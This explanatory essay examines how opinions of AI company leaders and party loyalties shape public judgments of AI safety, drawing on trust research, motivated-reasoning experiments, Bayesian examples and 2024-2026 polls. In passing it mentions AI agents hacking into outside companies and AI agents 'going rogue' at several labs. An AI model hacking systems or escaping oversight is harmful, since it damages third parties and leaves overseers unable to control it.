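# How Leader Reputation and Partisanship Shape Judgments of AI Safety

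## How people judge an AI system they cannot test themselves

Judgments of AI safety are people's opinions about whether an AI system, such as a chatbot or a driverless car, will do harm. Engineers form theirs partly by running tests. Almost everyone else has to rely on what the company claims, what the news reports, what friends think, or what sort of person seems to be in charge. A few scattered studies bear on how much impressions of the person in charge affect these judgments, and how much evidence of what the systems do still matters.

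Suppose Elon Musk's company xAI announces that its chatbot, Grok, refused 99 out of 100 requests for help with making a weapon. One reader thinks of Musk as a blunt engineer and believes the figure. Another thinks of him as a political operator and assumes that somebody at xAI chose requests that were easy to refuse. Neither has seen the requests, so each judges the chatbot by their opinion of Musk.

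Musk's leader reputation is what each reader thinks of him as a person, apart from anything he sells. Both readers use it here as a source cue, meaning information about who made or said something that helps people decide whether to trust it. A partisan cue is a source cue that shows which party or politician favors or opposes something. Behavioral evidence is any information about what an AI system does, such as test results, audits, incident records, crash rates and observed outputs. The 99% figure is behavioral evidence, but it comes with Musk's name attached.

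*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that allies of President Trump had chosen Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as the face of AI "doomerism". Its sources said he made an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had given roughly the same warning, calling for slower AI development after AI agents hacked into outside companies, but only Amodei became the target. The comparison isn't clean, since Amodei had also fallen out with the administration that year and was the best-known voice on the subject. The article also documents the tactics of political operatives, which may or may not work on the public.

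### What "safe" can mean

A person who calls a chatbot safe may mean that it is accurate and won't invent a drug dosage, that it is unbiased, or that it is secure and won't leak their conversations to a stranger. Or they may be thinking about society at large, and whether systems like this one will break into computer networks or slip out of human control. A chatbot can easily be safe in one of these senses but not another, since one that gets every fact right could also be very good at helping hackers.

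A leader's politics should matter to someone worried about political slant, but hardly at all to someone worried about leaked conversations. So if Republicans rate Grok ten points safer than Democrats do, that party gap (the difference between the two parties' answers to the same question) could come from beliefs about slant, beliefs about danger, or a mixture that nobody can separate afterwards. Some of the gap may come from ideological fit, the match between a user's politics and the politics the user sees in the system, since people may well call a chatbot safe when they mean that it agrees with them.

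Pollsters rarely ask about each meaning of "safe" separately, mostly for practical reasons. Asking four questions about each of five companies makes twenty questions, and respondents get tired. A single broad question is also easier to repeat every year, but it leaves each respondent to decide what "safe" means.

### The evidence that exists, and who sees it

Behavioral evidence about chatbots comes in three main forms. Developers publish test reports with their new models, often called "system cards". Outsiders run their own evaluations. Journalists, regulators and researchers track incidents, such as the hacking episodes above.

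In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) answered the charge that Anthropic's models lean to one side politically. He cited his company's own system cards, a Stanford study of how much bias users perceived in various models, and a Manhattan Institute study that found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most major rivals. He also noted that the Manhattan Institute is a conservative think tank. That label is a source cue meant to help skeptical conservatives believe the result, and it adds nothing to the measurement. The Stanford study measured perceptions, so it is weaker evidence of what the models do.

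Few laypeople get as far as weighing the evidence about an AI system's safety. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that 47% of registered voters surveyed in March 2026 had heard of Anthropic and 15% had heard of xAI. The figures measure only awareness, but people who have never heard of a company have presumably not read its test reports. Those who do find a report usually can't rerun the tests, because they lack the questions, the expertise or the version of the model that the company tested. California's law SB 53, which Amodei supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, but these describe what a company intends to do, and readers still have to trust that the company does it.

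Users can learn little about rare failures from their own conversations. Suppose a chatbot does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. A user who has had 200 conversations with it has about a 2% chance of having seen the problem. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations in a row without a failure, which is far more than an ordinary user will have. A screenshot of a bad answer proves that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often. Amodei has noted that anyone can cherry-pick outputs to make any model look politically biased. Incident counts should also be compared with usage, since the chatbot with the most users will tend to have the most incidents.

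### Three leaders

Three chief executives appear repeatedly in the evidence, and a voter could have noticed the politics of all three by late 2026.

Elon Musk runs xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX. He campaigned for Trump in 2024, led the Department of Government Efficiency early in Trump's second term, fell out with Trump when he left, and has since reconciled with him. Between July and October 2026, Musk spent more than $276 million trying to save the Republican majorities in Congress, which made him the biggest known donor of the midterms, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026).

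Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is harder to place politically. He once gave prominently to Democrats and publicly attacked Trump, but later donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund (Fortune, 2025). By July 2025 he was calling himself "politically homeless", in a post that Lutz described as a break with the Democrats (*Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself ‘politically homeless’*, 2025). In June 2026 he said that he would not donate to the midterms and wanted money out of politics, according to a Chinese newswire item (Sina Finance, *OpenAI首席执行官称自己不打算为2026年美国中期选举捐*, 2026). That same week he told Senator Bernie Sanders that he favored public equity in AI companies, though not the 50% stake that Sanders wants, according to people familiar with the meeting (ABC News, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, 2026).

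Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and says that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics". He has praised Trump's AI Action Plan but opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. News broke in July 2026 that he had given $1 million to a super PAC that campaigns for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Trump has rejected the safeguards Amodei calls for, though the two had a private dinner in September, according to CBS News (*Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

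A leader's reputation can lag well behind his positions. The day after the November midterms, and five months after the meeting with Sanders, Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Makes Weird Tweet After Bruising Midterm Results*, still presented Altman as someone who had spent years at the president's side. A leader's politics may also differ from those of his employees. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed the congressional candidate Alex Bores, who defended the right of states to regulate AI safety. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. A voter who wants to judge OpenAI's safety culture by its politics therefore has to choose between the politics of its leaders and those of its employees. Anthropic has been trying to avoid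 a party label. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates on AI*, reported that the company wants to brief serious candidates "in both parties" before the 2028 election.

Some critics think this attention to personalities is a mistake. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argued that public discussion of chief executives' moral character suits them because it displaces discussion of how to regulate their companies. She may be right about what people should discuss, but that is a separate question from what they base their judgments on.

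### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Judging a product by its maker can be reasonable. If you can't check a test result, it makes sense to ask whether the person who published it would have published a bad one. It is harder to say which facts about that person are relevant, but a model of trust from management research can help.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Chatbot users generally have little ability to monitor or control the system they rely on. The paper argued that three perceived qualities make someone trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so you might trust a colleague to do the analysis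 but not to deal with an important customer. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the perception that the other party follows principles you find acceptable.

Politics most easily affects judgments of integrity, because the definition requires principles that the person judging finds "acceptable". A Republican could grant that Amodei has been perfectly consistent and still, in keeping with that definition, rate his integrity low because his principles seem wrong. Politics can also affect judgments of benevolence. A Democrat who sees Musk spending a fortune to defeat her party may doubt that he wishes people like her well. But this fits the definition of benevolence less closely, because Mayer and colleagues had in mind a personal attachment, like a mentor's to a protégé, and no chief executive has that with millions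 of strangers.

A leader's politics should matter least when people judge technical ability. Musk's donations are almost no evidence of whether his engineers can stop a model from leaking data. If people's ratings of technical competence follow their politics anyway, the cause could be a halo effect, in which a general liking or disliking affects judgments of separate qualities, or motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want.

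Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people have heard about someone from others but have had few dealings with them. Most users never get past that stage with a chief executive. If the proposal applies to them, users rely most on integrity, the quality most exposed to politics. It is far from certain that it does, because the model describes two specific parties in an organization, and Mayer and colleagues offered this as a proposition for others to test.

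The same model separates the perceived risk of a situation from trust in the person, so trust can't stand in for a judgment of safety. Someone can trust Amodei completely and still think that advanced AI is dangerous, partly because he has repeatedly said it is. Behavior is an even weaker guide to how safe people think a system is. Mayer and colleagues noted that people cooperate with parties they distrust when they lack alternatives. For example, an employee whose firm has bought only one chatbot will use it even if they distrust the company that made it.

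### The study that would answer the question

In real life, people encounter the leader and the system together. Someone who dislikes Musk and thinks Grok is unsafe may be reacting to Musk, to things Grok has done, or to both. Asking them won't show which, but an experiment could. The basic method is a split-ballot experiment, which randomly gives survey respondents different wordings of a question so that researchers can measure the effect of the wording. The ideal version would vary the leader's identity and the system's safety record independently, then ask how safe the system is, with a separate question for each meaning of "safe".

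Take the simplest case, with two leaders and two records. The average safety rating is then

$$S = a + bL + cR + dLR$$

where L is 0 for Altman and 1 for Musk, and R is 0 for a poor record and 1 for a clean one. Here b is the effect of swapping the name when the record is poor, c is what a clean record adds under Altman, and d is how much more or less a clean record adds under Musk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Democrats rate Altman's system 3 out of 10 with a poor record and 7 with a clean one, and Musk's system 2 and 3. Then b is −1, c is 4 and d is −3. The clean record is worth four points to Altman and one to Musk. Researchers would have to do the sum separately for Republicans, because the name may push the two parties in opposite directions and the average could come out near zero while both groups were reacting strongly.

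Respondents could be reasonable even if d were large and negative. If they suspect that Musk's company doctors its reports, they should discount them. A good study would therefore also vary who did the testing. If respondents still discounted the results when an independent laboratory ran the tests, the discount would be much harder to defend.

Using real names complicates the results, because "Musk" also brings to mind Tesla, SpaceX and everything people have read about Grok. An invented executive with randomly assigned politics would avoid that, but the study would then test a reputation that no real person has. All the evidence on leaders, parties and AI should be judged by whether the researchers varied the leader, varied the record, and asked about safety itself rather than a related topic.

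In a study from Singapore, *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) had 600 people grade short descriptions of unnamed AI companies. The descriptions independently varied traits derived from ability, integrity and benevolence. A company with every trait at its lowest level scored about 2.9. Giving full explanations of how its technology works added 1.82 points, seeing the technology's benefits for society while listening to customers added 1.52, and having technology that could cope with a variety of complex environments added 0.14. Participants never read any explanations, so being told that the company provided them was enough to raise its score.

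The least transparent company described to participants explained nothing, while the least reliable one still made technology that worked in standard conditions. The results therefore don't show that people care about a company's conduct and hardly at all about its product. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the technology would be good enough for their needs. No description mentioned a system that had hurt someone or failed a safety test, and none named a leader or a party. Participants graded their trust in a company, so the grades don't show how the same 600 people would have judged safety if the company had a bad record and was led by Musk.

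## Why views of the maker may shape views of the product

If people rated the same chatbot, with the same safety record, as less safe under Musk than under Altman, that result alone wouldn't show why. Their dislike of Musk might spread to everything he makes. They might also be using their opinion of him in place of knowledge they lack, reasonably treating his involvement as evidence about safety, or following their political group. These four explanations predict different things about what would change people's minds. Researchers developed them by studying teachers, hazards, ballot measures and issues like climate change, and only the work on hazards comes close to measuring judgments of safety.

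### Halo effects and missing knowledge

In the weak form of the halo effect, people use their liking for someone to guess at what they don't know, so a person who likes Altman and has never thought about ChatGPT's security assumes it is probably good. In the strong form, liking someone changes how people see even what they can observe directly.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested the strong form of the effect on 118 students at the University of Michigan. Each student watched a seven-minute interview with a psychology instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent. Half saw him play a warm and flexible teacher, while the others saw him play a cold one who said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. They all then rated how much they would like him, along with his looks, mannerisms and accent.

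The warm version scored 5.48 for likability on an eight-point scale and the cold version 3.18. Most students who saw the warm teacher found his looks appealing, while most who saw the cold one found the same man's looks irritating, and his mannerisms got much the same treatment. The accent divided the warm group about evenly, but the great majority of the cold group disliked it. He might simply have smiled more when he was being nice, so Nisbett and Wilson played both tapes without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed. (A silent tape can't rule out that he softened his accent.)

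The students were mostly unaware of this. When the researchers asked some of them whether their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings, most said no. Other students, who had seen the cold version, were asked instead whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and they said these had made them like him less. If people judge chatbots in the same way, someone whose dislike of Musk has lowered their opinion of Grok may sincerely say they dislike Musk because Grok is unsafe.

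Nisbett and Wilson measured ratings of a man, whereas a chatbot is a company's product. They cited a closer case by Landy and Sigall (1974), in which male students gave an essay higher marks when they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was fairly poor. Those students could judge the whole essay, and most chatbot users have less to go on. The halo effect distinctively predicts that liking should improve judgments even when the reason for it is irrelevant. Someone who warms to Amodei after an interview about his childhood should think Claude is more secure, and perhaps also rate unrelated features, such as its logo, more highly.

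A second explanation is that people rely on trust when they know little about a technology. Risk researchers call this "social trust", which Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, as quoted by InterPARES Trust, define as a willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing a technology or a danger. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, how much they trusted the authorities in charge, and how much they knew about each hazard. Trust correlated strongly with perceived risk and benefit when people knew little about a hazard, but there was no significant correlation when they knew a lot. On this account, opinions of a company's leader should matter less as people learn about its systems.

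That prediction has not held up well. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 33 hazards and 1,070 people, about twelve times the original sample. People who trusted the authorities still saw less risk, but the link was slightly stronger among those who felt knowledgeable (a standardized coefficient of −0.18) than among those who felt ignorant (−0.15). The difference is tiny, but it is opposite to the predicted direction. "Knowledge" here means how much people thought they knew.

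An exploratory analysis by Pauer and colleagues suggested that a lack of personal control may matter more than a lack of knowledge. Trust predicted perceived risk slightly better among people who felt they had less control over the hazard. Most chatbot users seem to be in that position, but AI wasn't among the hazards studied, and the questions concerned regulators. In the team's earlier studies, a similar pattern appeared for trust in authorities but not for trust in industry, so it may not apply to chief executives. All these results are also correlations, and people who think aviation is safe may trust aviation regulators for that reason.

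### Shortcuts and group loyalties

Political scientists have a more favorable view of people who judge by the source. *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004) is a set of slides on the theory in Lupia's 1998 book with Mathew McCubbins. It defines a competent voter as one who would make the same choice with different or better information. By that standard, a person can be both ignorant and competent. Lupia's example is a California election with five competing initiatives on insurance reform, in which badly informed voters could use endorsements to vote much like well-informed ones.

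The theory treats persuasion as a game. A speaker, who may be lying, tells a voter that one option is better or worse than another. She doesn't know whether he shares her interests or knows anything about the subject. In the basic model, he can persuade her only if she thinks it more likely than not that they share interests, and sees some chance that he is informed. Both conditions concern her perceptions, so she can meet them and still be fooled, and she chooses well only if those perceptions are correct.

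Outside forces can make up for a speaker's doubtful character. Lupia lists a chance that somebody will verify the statement, a penalty for lying, and a visible sacrifice that the speaker makes to speak. In laboratory tests, subjects won a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. They had help from an advisor who was sometimes paid when they were right and sometimes when they were wrong. The experimenters varied what subjects knew about the advisor's interests, and in some rounds added fines or verification. Lupia reports that people chose competently in a range of these settings.

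An AI company that cares only about sales will call its system safe whether or not it is, so readers should give the claim little weight. But they have no reason to believe the opposite, because such a company differs from the hostile advisor in this game, who wants the subject to lose and therefore always lies.

Lupia and McCubbins also ran a survey experiment with 1,464 people. Most respondents heard that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on more prisons. They then said whether the spending was a good idea, how much the host knew about it, and how often they agreed with him. Lupia concluded that a shared ideology persuades people only through perceived agreement and perceived knowledge. If he is right, a Republican who sees Musk as being on their side must also think he knows what he is talking about before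 believing him about Grok's safety. But the experiment didn't randomly assign opinions about the hosts' knowledge, and respondents who liked the message may have rated the host as more knowledgeable because of it.

If people use cues as shortcuts, they should rely on them less once they have better information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence* reports two large experiments that tested this. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder without that information did not. Although the experiments concerned policies, the result suggests that telling people to think carefully about Grok won't do much to reduce the influence of their views of Musk unless they also have information about Grok itself.

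The fourth and least flattering explanation comes from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, who has argued that people engage in identity-protective reasoning, a kind of motivated reasoning that keeps their beliefs in line with those of the groups they belong to. Holding the wrong opinion of nuclear power may affect how a person's friends treat them, even though one person's opinion has no effect on nuclear power itself. A post on Cultural Cognition, the site for this research, attributes polarization over climate change, gun control, the HPV vaccine and fracking to such reasoning. It treats political outlook only as a decent indicator of which groups people have ties to, and doesn't assume that ordinary people are obsessed with politics.

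On this account, a party gap should appear where an opinion signals which group a person belongs to, and good information won't necessarily close it. An opinion about Grok might be such a signal, since Musk's political allegiance is widely known. People seem unlikely to lose friends over their opinion of Google's Gemini. Kahan has also looked for this kind of reasoning in an experiment on nanotechnology, a technology most people have barely heard of.

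A stronger version of the idea is that clever people are the most biased, because they are better at explaining away what they don't want to hear. *Bayesian or biased?* tested this by comparing people's political beliefs after they received new information with what an unbiased reasoner would have believed. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, ended up closer to the unbiased reasoner's beliefs. This is evidence against the stronger version, but it doesn't refute the basic idea.

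### Two readers of one report

The benchmark in that study is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a belief in light of new evidence. Suppose two readers both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is safe. Its maker then publishes a favorable safety report. How far each reader should move depends on how likely they think such a report was in the first place:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

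Here p is the starting belief, a is the chance of a favorable report if the system is safe, and b is the chance of one if it isn't.

Two readers who are each 50% confident that an AI system is safe can draw different conclusions from the same favorable report. Reader A thinks such a report would appear 90% of the time if the system is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't, so A ends up 75% confident that the system is safe (0.45 / 0.60). Reader B distrusts the company's leader and assumes that the company would find a way to publish good news almost regardless. B puts the figures at 90% and 85%, and so ends up only about 51% confident (0.45 / 0.875).

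The two readers started from the same belief, read the same report and applied the same rule, yet they now disagree by 24 points. Neither made a reasoning error, but an observer who saw only their answers might well conclude that B was refusing to accept the evidence.

More favorable reports would widen the gap for a while. After five, if each counts as separate evidence, A is more than 99% confident and B is at 57%. B would need about 19 reports to reach the confidence A had after one. A third reader could follow the same rule and become less confident. If they think companies with something to hide publish favorable reports 80% of the time, compared with 60% for companies with safe systems, one such report should lower their confidence from 50% to 43%.

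But Bayes' rule only shows whether the conclusion follows from the estimates, not whether B's 85% is a good estimate. B may have reached that figure by studying how the company has behaved, or picked it because they strongly dislike its leader.

### Telling distrust from motivated reasoning

This makes motivated reasoning hard to detect, because a person with a motive and a person with an honest low opinion of the source can give identical answers. Druckman and McGrath (2019) made this point, and *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) applied it to two of the field's standard experiments. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary which political side its conclusion suits. In the other, they keep the information the same but vary which party endorses it. If people rate the study or the information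 more highly when it suits their side, researchers often conclude that those people wanted to believe it.

Switching the company named as the source of a test result changes more than what people want to be true. Telling a Democrat that the result comes from Musk's company may make her hope it is wrong, but it also gives her a reason to think it might be. An experiment can isolate the motive only if the switch affects her answer through the motive alone. Tappin and colleagues argued that these designs often don't meet this requirement.

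Showing that people get the facts wrong in a politically convenient direction is not enough either. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi had 76 people in Rome sort news items into true and false. They tended to accept false stories that suited their politics and reject true ones that didn't. This tendency grew stronger in the last round, when an AI system showed its estimate of whether each story was true. Manghi points out that people may simply read ambiguous evidence in light of what they already believe. The last round also used different stories, so the AI system may not have caused the change. The experiment measured judgments of news, and the participants didn't know that the estimates came from Grok.

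A better test is to vary the order of the evidence, which shouldn't matter to a Bayesian. Someone who learns who made a chatbot and then reads its test results should end up with the same belief as someone who gets the results first. If knowing the maker leads people to skim or forget results they don't like, the maker's name should affect their beliefs more when it comes first.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested how party endorsements and arguments affect support for ballot propositions. They chose propositions with real supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully show either party's politicians in favor. Each of the 1,500 participants judged six propositions after seeing, in random order, a partisan endorsement and a short argument for or against each one. An endorsement from their own party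 raised support by about 12 percentage points compared with one from the other party, while a favorable argument raised it by about 4 or 5 points compared with an unfavorable one. If party cues distorted how people took in the arguments, the endorsement should have had more effect when it came first. The estimated difference was slightly below zero, and the data ruled out an increase of more than one point. So party cues had a big effect, but there was no sign that they distorted how people took in the arguments.

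The second experiment, which did not involve political parties, assigned 1,500 people to argue for or against three propositions, with a bonus for being persuasive. Those who argued in favor ended up about 7 points more supportive than those who argued against, even if they learned their side only after reading the information. If they knew their side beforehand, the difference grew by another 4.7 points. Little and Nunnari concluded that arguing a side causes more motivated reasoning than partisanship does. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, a study of information about the Affordable Care Act, is at least compatible with that conclusion, as its title suggests. Someone who regularly defends Musk online may be in much the same position as the participants in the experiment.

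Partisan motives can't be ruled out yet, for two reasons. The experiment used fairly neutral propositions, chosen because people didn't already associate them with a party, but people do associate Musk with one. Partisan motives may also have shaped people's beliefs before the experiment began. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that their method would miss this, and think almost any other method would too.

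Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found motivated reasoning in an experiment designed to rule out prior beliefs as the explanation. In a similar study of AI, participants would guess how many harmful answers Grok gives in 10,000 conversations, choosing a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They would then see a message, from a source that may or may not be reliable, saying that the true number is higher or lower than their guess. Because they consider both equally likely, the message gives them no evidence about whether the source is reliable. If people who dislike Musk trusted "higher" messages more than "lower" ones, their prior beliefs couldn't explain it. Thaler found this sort of bias on immigration, crime, climate change, gun laws and several other subjects.

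The two results may not conflict, because Thaler chose topics that people already fight about, while Little and Nunnari avoided such topics. AI companies probably fall in between, with xAI closer to Thaler's topics. But Thaler measured trust in messages, and Little and Nunnari measured support for ballot measures, so neither study shows how large the bias would be in a judgment of safety.

Researchers could also ask people for their estimates before showing them a report. Reader B's figures imply that B's confidence should fall from 50% to 40% if the company fails to produce a favorable report. A reader who gives the same figures in advance, but then gives little weight to a good report and drops to 10% after a bad one, isn't following their own estimates. This could be an arithmetic mistake, but if people made it mainly about companies whose leaders they disliked, motivated reasoning would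 be the more likely explanation.

### When a leader's reputation is good evidence

Information about a leader is good evidence about a system if it should change one of the three numbers in the formula, as facts about how the leader runs the company often should. A chief executive typically has a large say in how much the company spends on safety testing, whether it releases a model with known problems on schedule, and which results it makes public. If a chief executive has overruled the testers to meet a launch date, readers should start out less confident that the next model is safe. If the same person also hid the testers' findings, readers should raise their estimate of b, because a favorable report from that company would be weaker evidence of safety.

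A leader's opinions on abortion or immigration should normally change none of the three numbers. They are relevant for a reader who uses "safe" to mean "unbiased", because leaders sometimes intervene in their products' answers. Views on AI regulation are harder to interpret, because a chief executive who fights a disclosure law may have something to hide or may just think it is a bad law.

A leader's conduct can bear on the company's safety claims even when the leader's political opinions, such as views on tax policy, do not. If a leader has lied to investors about something unrelated to AI, everybody has a reason to doubt the company's safety reports, because a person who is dishonest about one subject is more likely to be dishonest about others.

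The leader's reputation also becomes less useful as other people gain control over what the public hears. Suppose Reader B learns that there is a 50% chance that an auditor will replace the company's report with a fully accurate one. The chance of a favorable report is then 95% if the system is safe and 42.5% if it isn't. After a favorable report, B should now put the chance that the system is safe at 69% instead of 51%, even though their opinion of the leader hasn't changed.

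B's distrust should also depend on the company's record. B assumes that a company like this publishes good news at least 85% of the time, whatever its systems are like. Suppose it has published ten reports and four of them admitted serious problems. If B's assumption were right, there would be at most a 5% chance of four or more such reports, so B would need to explain the record. The earlier Reader B made no mistake, but the same can't be said of a reader who sees this record and still says 85%.

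## Opinion polls on AI companies and their leaders

Polls can show whether opinions of AI companies differ by party and whether the difference is growing, but they are much worse at showing why. The main American polls measure different things, including confidence in companies, corporate reputation, trust in leaders, and which side people take in a dispute. None of them measures how safe people think a particular company's AI system is.

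### The parties trade places

In August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). By February 2026, 13 months into Trump's second term, the Republican figure had fallen to 61% and the Democratic figure had risen to 74%.

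Pew also asked how much confidence people had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats expressed little or no confidence. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. The national figure was 59% in both years, so it does not show this partisan shift. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a margin of error of a little over two points for each party, so the 12-point gap is well beyond sampling noise.

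Two other projects found a similar pattern with different questions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The Rutgers sample came from an online panel that doesn't recruit at random, so it is weaker evidence than Pew's. Axios reported that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

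After a president who embraced the AI industry took office, Democrats' and Republicans' trust in AI companies moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, reversing the gap between them. We would expect this if many people take their view of AI partly from whether their own side supports it. A constant Democratic worry about corporate power doesn't explain the reversal well, because Democrats should then have distrusted the companies more in 2024 too. News that reached everyone, such as reports of better models or worse accidents, should mostly have moved both parties in the same direction.

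The inference is much weaker for the question about the government, because the people doing the regulating changed between the two surveys. A Democrat who trusted Biden's officials and doesn't trust Trump's may have judged both groups carefully, and has no reason to give the same answer twice. The 20-point rise among Democrats is therefore the largest change in the Pew data but the least useful as evidence of partisan cues.

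The companies are a better test, because OpenAI and Google sell the same chatbots to Democrats and Republicans. But their circumstances also changed, as the new administration focused on deregulation and reversed earlier federal oversight (Washington Times, 2026). Someone who thinks companies behave well only under oversight should have lost confidence in them in 2025, regardless of who was president.

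### What else changed between 2024 and 2026

Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026. Some people who gave Pew an opinion in 2024 very likely didn't have one, and the later answers may partly be first impressions.

People also began to worry about their jobs. Axios reported that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. Age probably explains very little of this gap, although Axios suggested it was part of the reason because younger voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. In the same poll, 42% of Gen Z and 33% of millennials expected AI to harm people like them. If the share of Gen Z were ten percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share of millennials ten points lower, age would account for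 about one point of the eight-point gap.

The leaders' politics became more visible in the same period, so people could have taken a partisan cue from the president, the chief executives or both. The Harris data give some reason to think that the executives had less influence. Axios reported widening partisan gaps for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X as well as OpenAI, and few Americans could say who runs TikTok. If people were mainly reacting to individual leaders, the trends should have differed between companies according to who led them. Anthropic's trend did differ, but most of the others were similar.

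Some of the movement could come from people changing parties. If a few million people who liked AI became Republicans after 2024, the Republican average would rise without anyone changing their mind about AI. To rule this out, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after the change of president and sort them by their original party. Pew has only two readings, 18 months apart. More frequent surveys would help identify the cause, since a reversal within weeks of the inauguration would point towards partisan cues, while a slow drift would fit job worries better.

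General opinion of AI can move quickly for no obvious reason. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found 46% of Americans favorable to AI and 45% unfavorable in early October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Net favorability rose ten points with no change of president.

### Which leaders people trust, and which they have heard of

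In August 2026, the television channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. The question measures leader reputation, mostly integrity and benevolence. TechSpot reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. Altman had 31%, Musk 30% and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta 29%, a tie given the margin of error of about three points. Amodei came seventh with 24%, ahead of only Peter Thiel and Alex Karp of the defense and data company Palantir.

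Amodei did not beat Musk on this question, even though he constantly talks about safety. This may be because many respondents didn't know who he was. For five of the nine leaders, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the share of respondents who said they didn't trust them. In each case, that share and the share who said they did add up to exactly 100%. Either respondents had no way to say that they had never heard of someone, or the published figures leave out those who said so.

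If respondents who did not know of Amodei had to choose, "don't trust" was the natural answer. If only 40% of the sample knew who he was and everyone else chose "don't trust", his 24% would mean that 60% of the people who knew of him trusted him, twice Musk's rating. This is only a guess about the sample, and Nadella's result counts against it, because he is not very famous either and still came first. Some respondents may have rated Nadella by their opinion of Microsoft, which would be a halo effect from the company to its leader.

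Incidents don't obviously explain how the leaders ranked. TechSpot mentioned AI agents going rogue at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, whose leaders came second, fourth and seventh. Musk's 30% is an average, and could combine high trust among members of one party with almost none among members of the other.

Some polls don't name individual leaders. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked in November about the leaders of major AI companies as a group, and Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked whether AI companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. These questions can track the industry's standing, but a respondent who admires Amodei and despises Musk has to give one answer for both.

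Caliber's *Big Tech CEOs* asked Americans to match 12 technology companies to their founders or chief executives. Fewer than half made the correct match for any leader except Musk and Zuckerberg. This limits how much a leader's reputation can affect opinions of the company. Voters who don't know that Altman runs OpenAI can't hold his politics against ChatGPT, although they may still see AI in general as a Trump project.

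Caliber also had people rate the leaders and the companies. Republicans thought more highly of Musk and Jeff Bezos, while Democrats preferred Zuckerberg. Bezos scored much worse than Amazon, which had the best reputation of the 12. His poor reputation evidently hasn't ruined the company's, perhaps because customers can judge its deliveries from experience. Few people have such experience with the smaller chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 8% of adults used Grok and 6% used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

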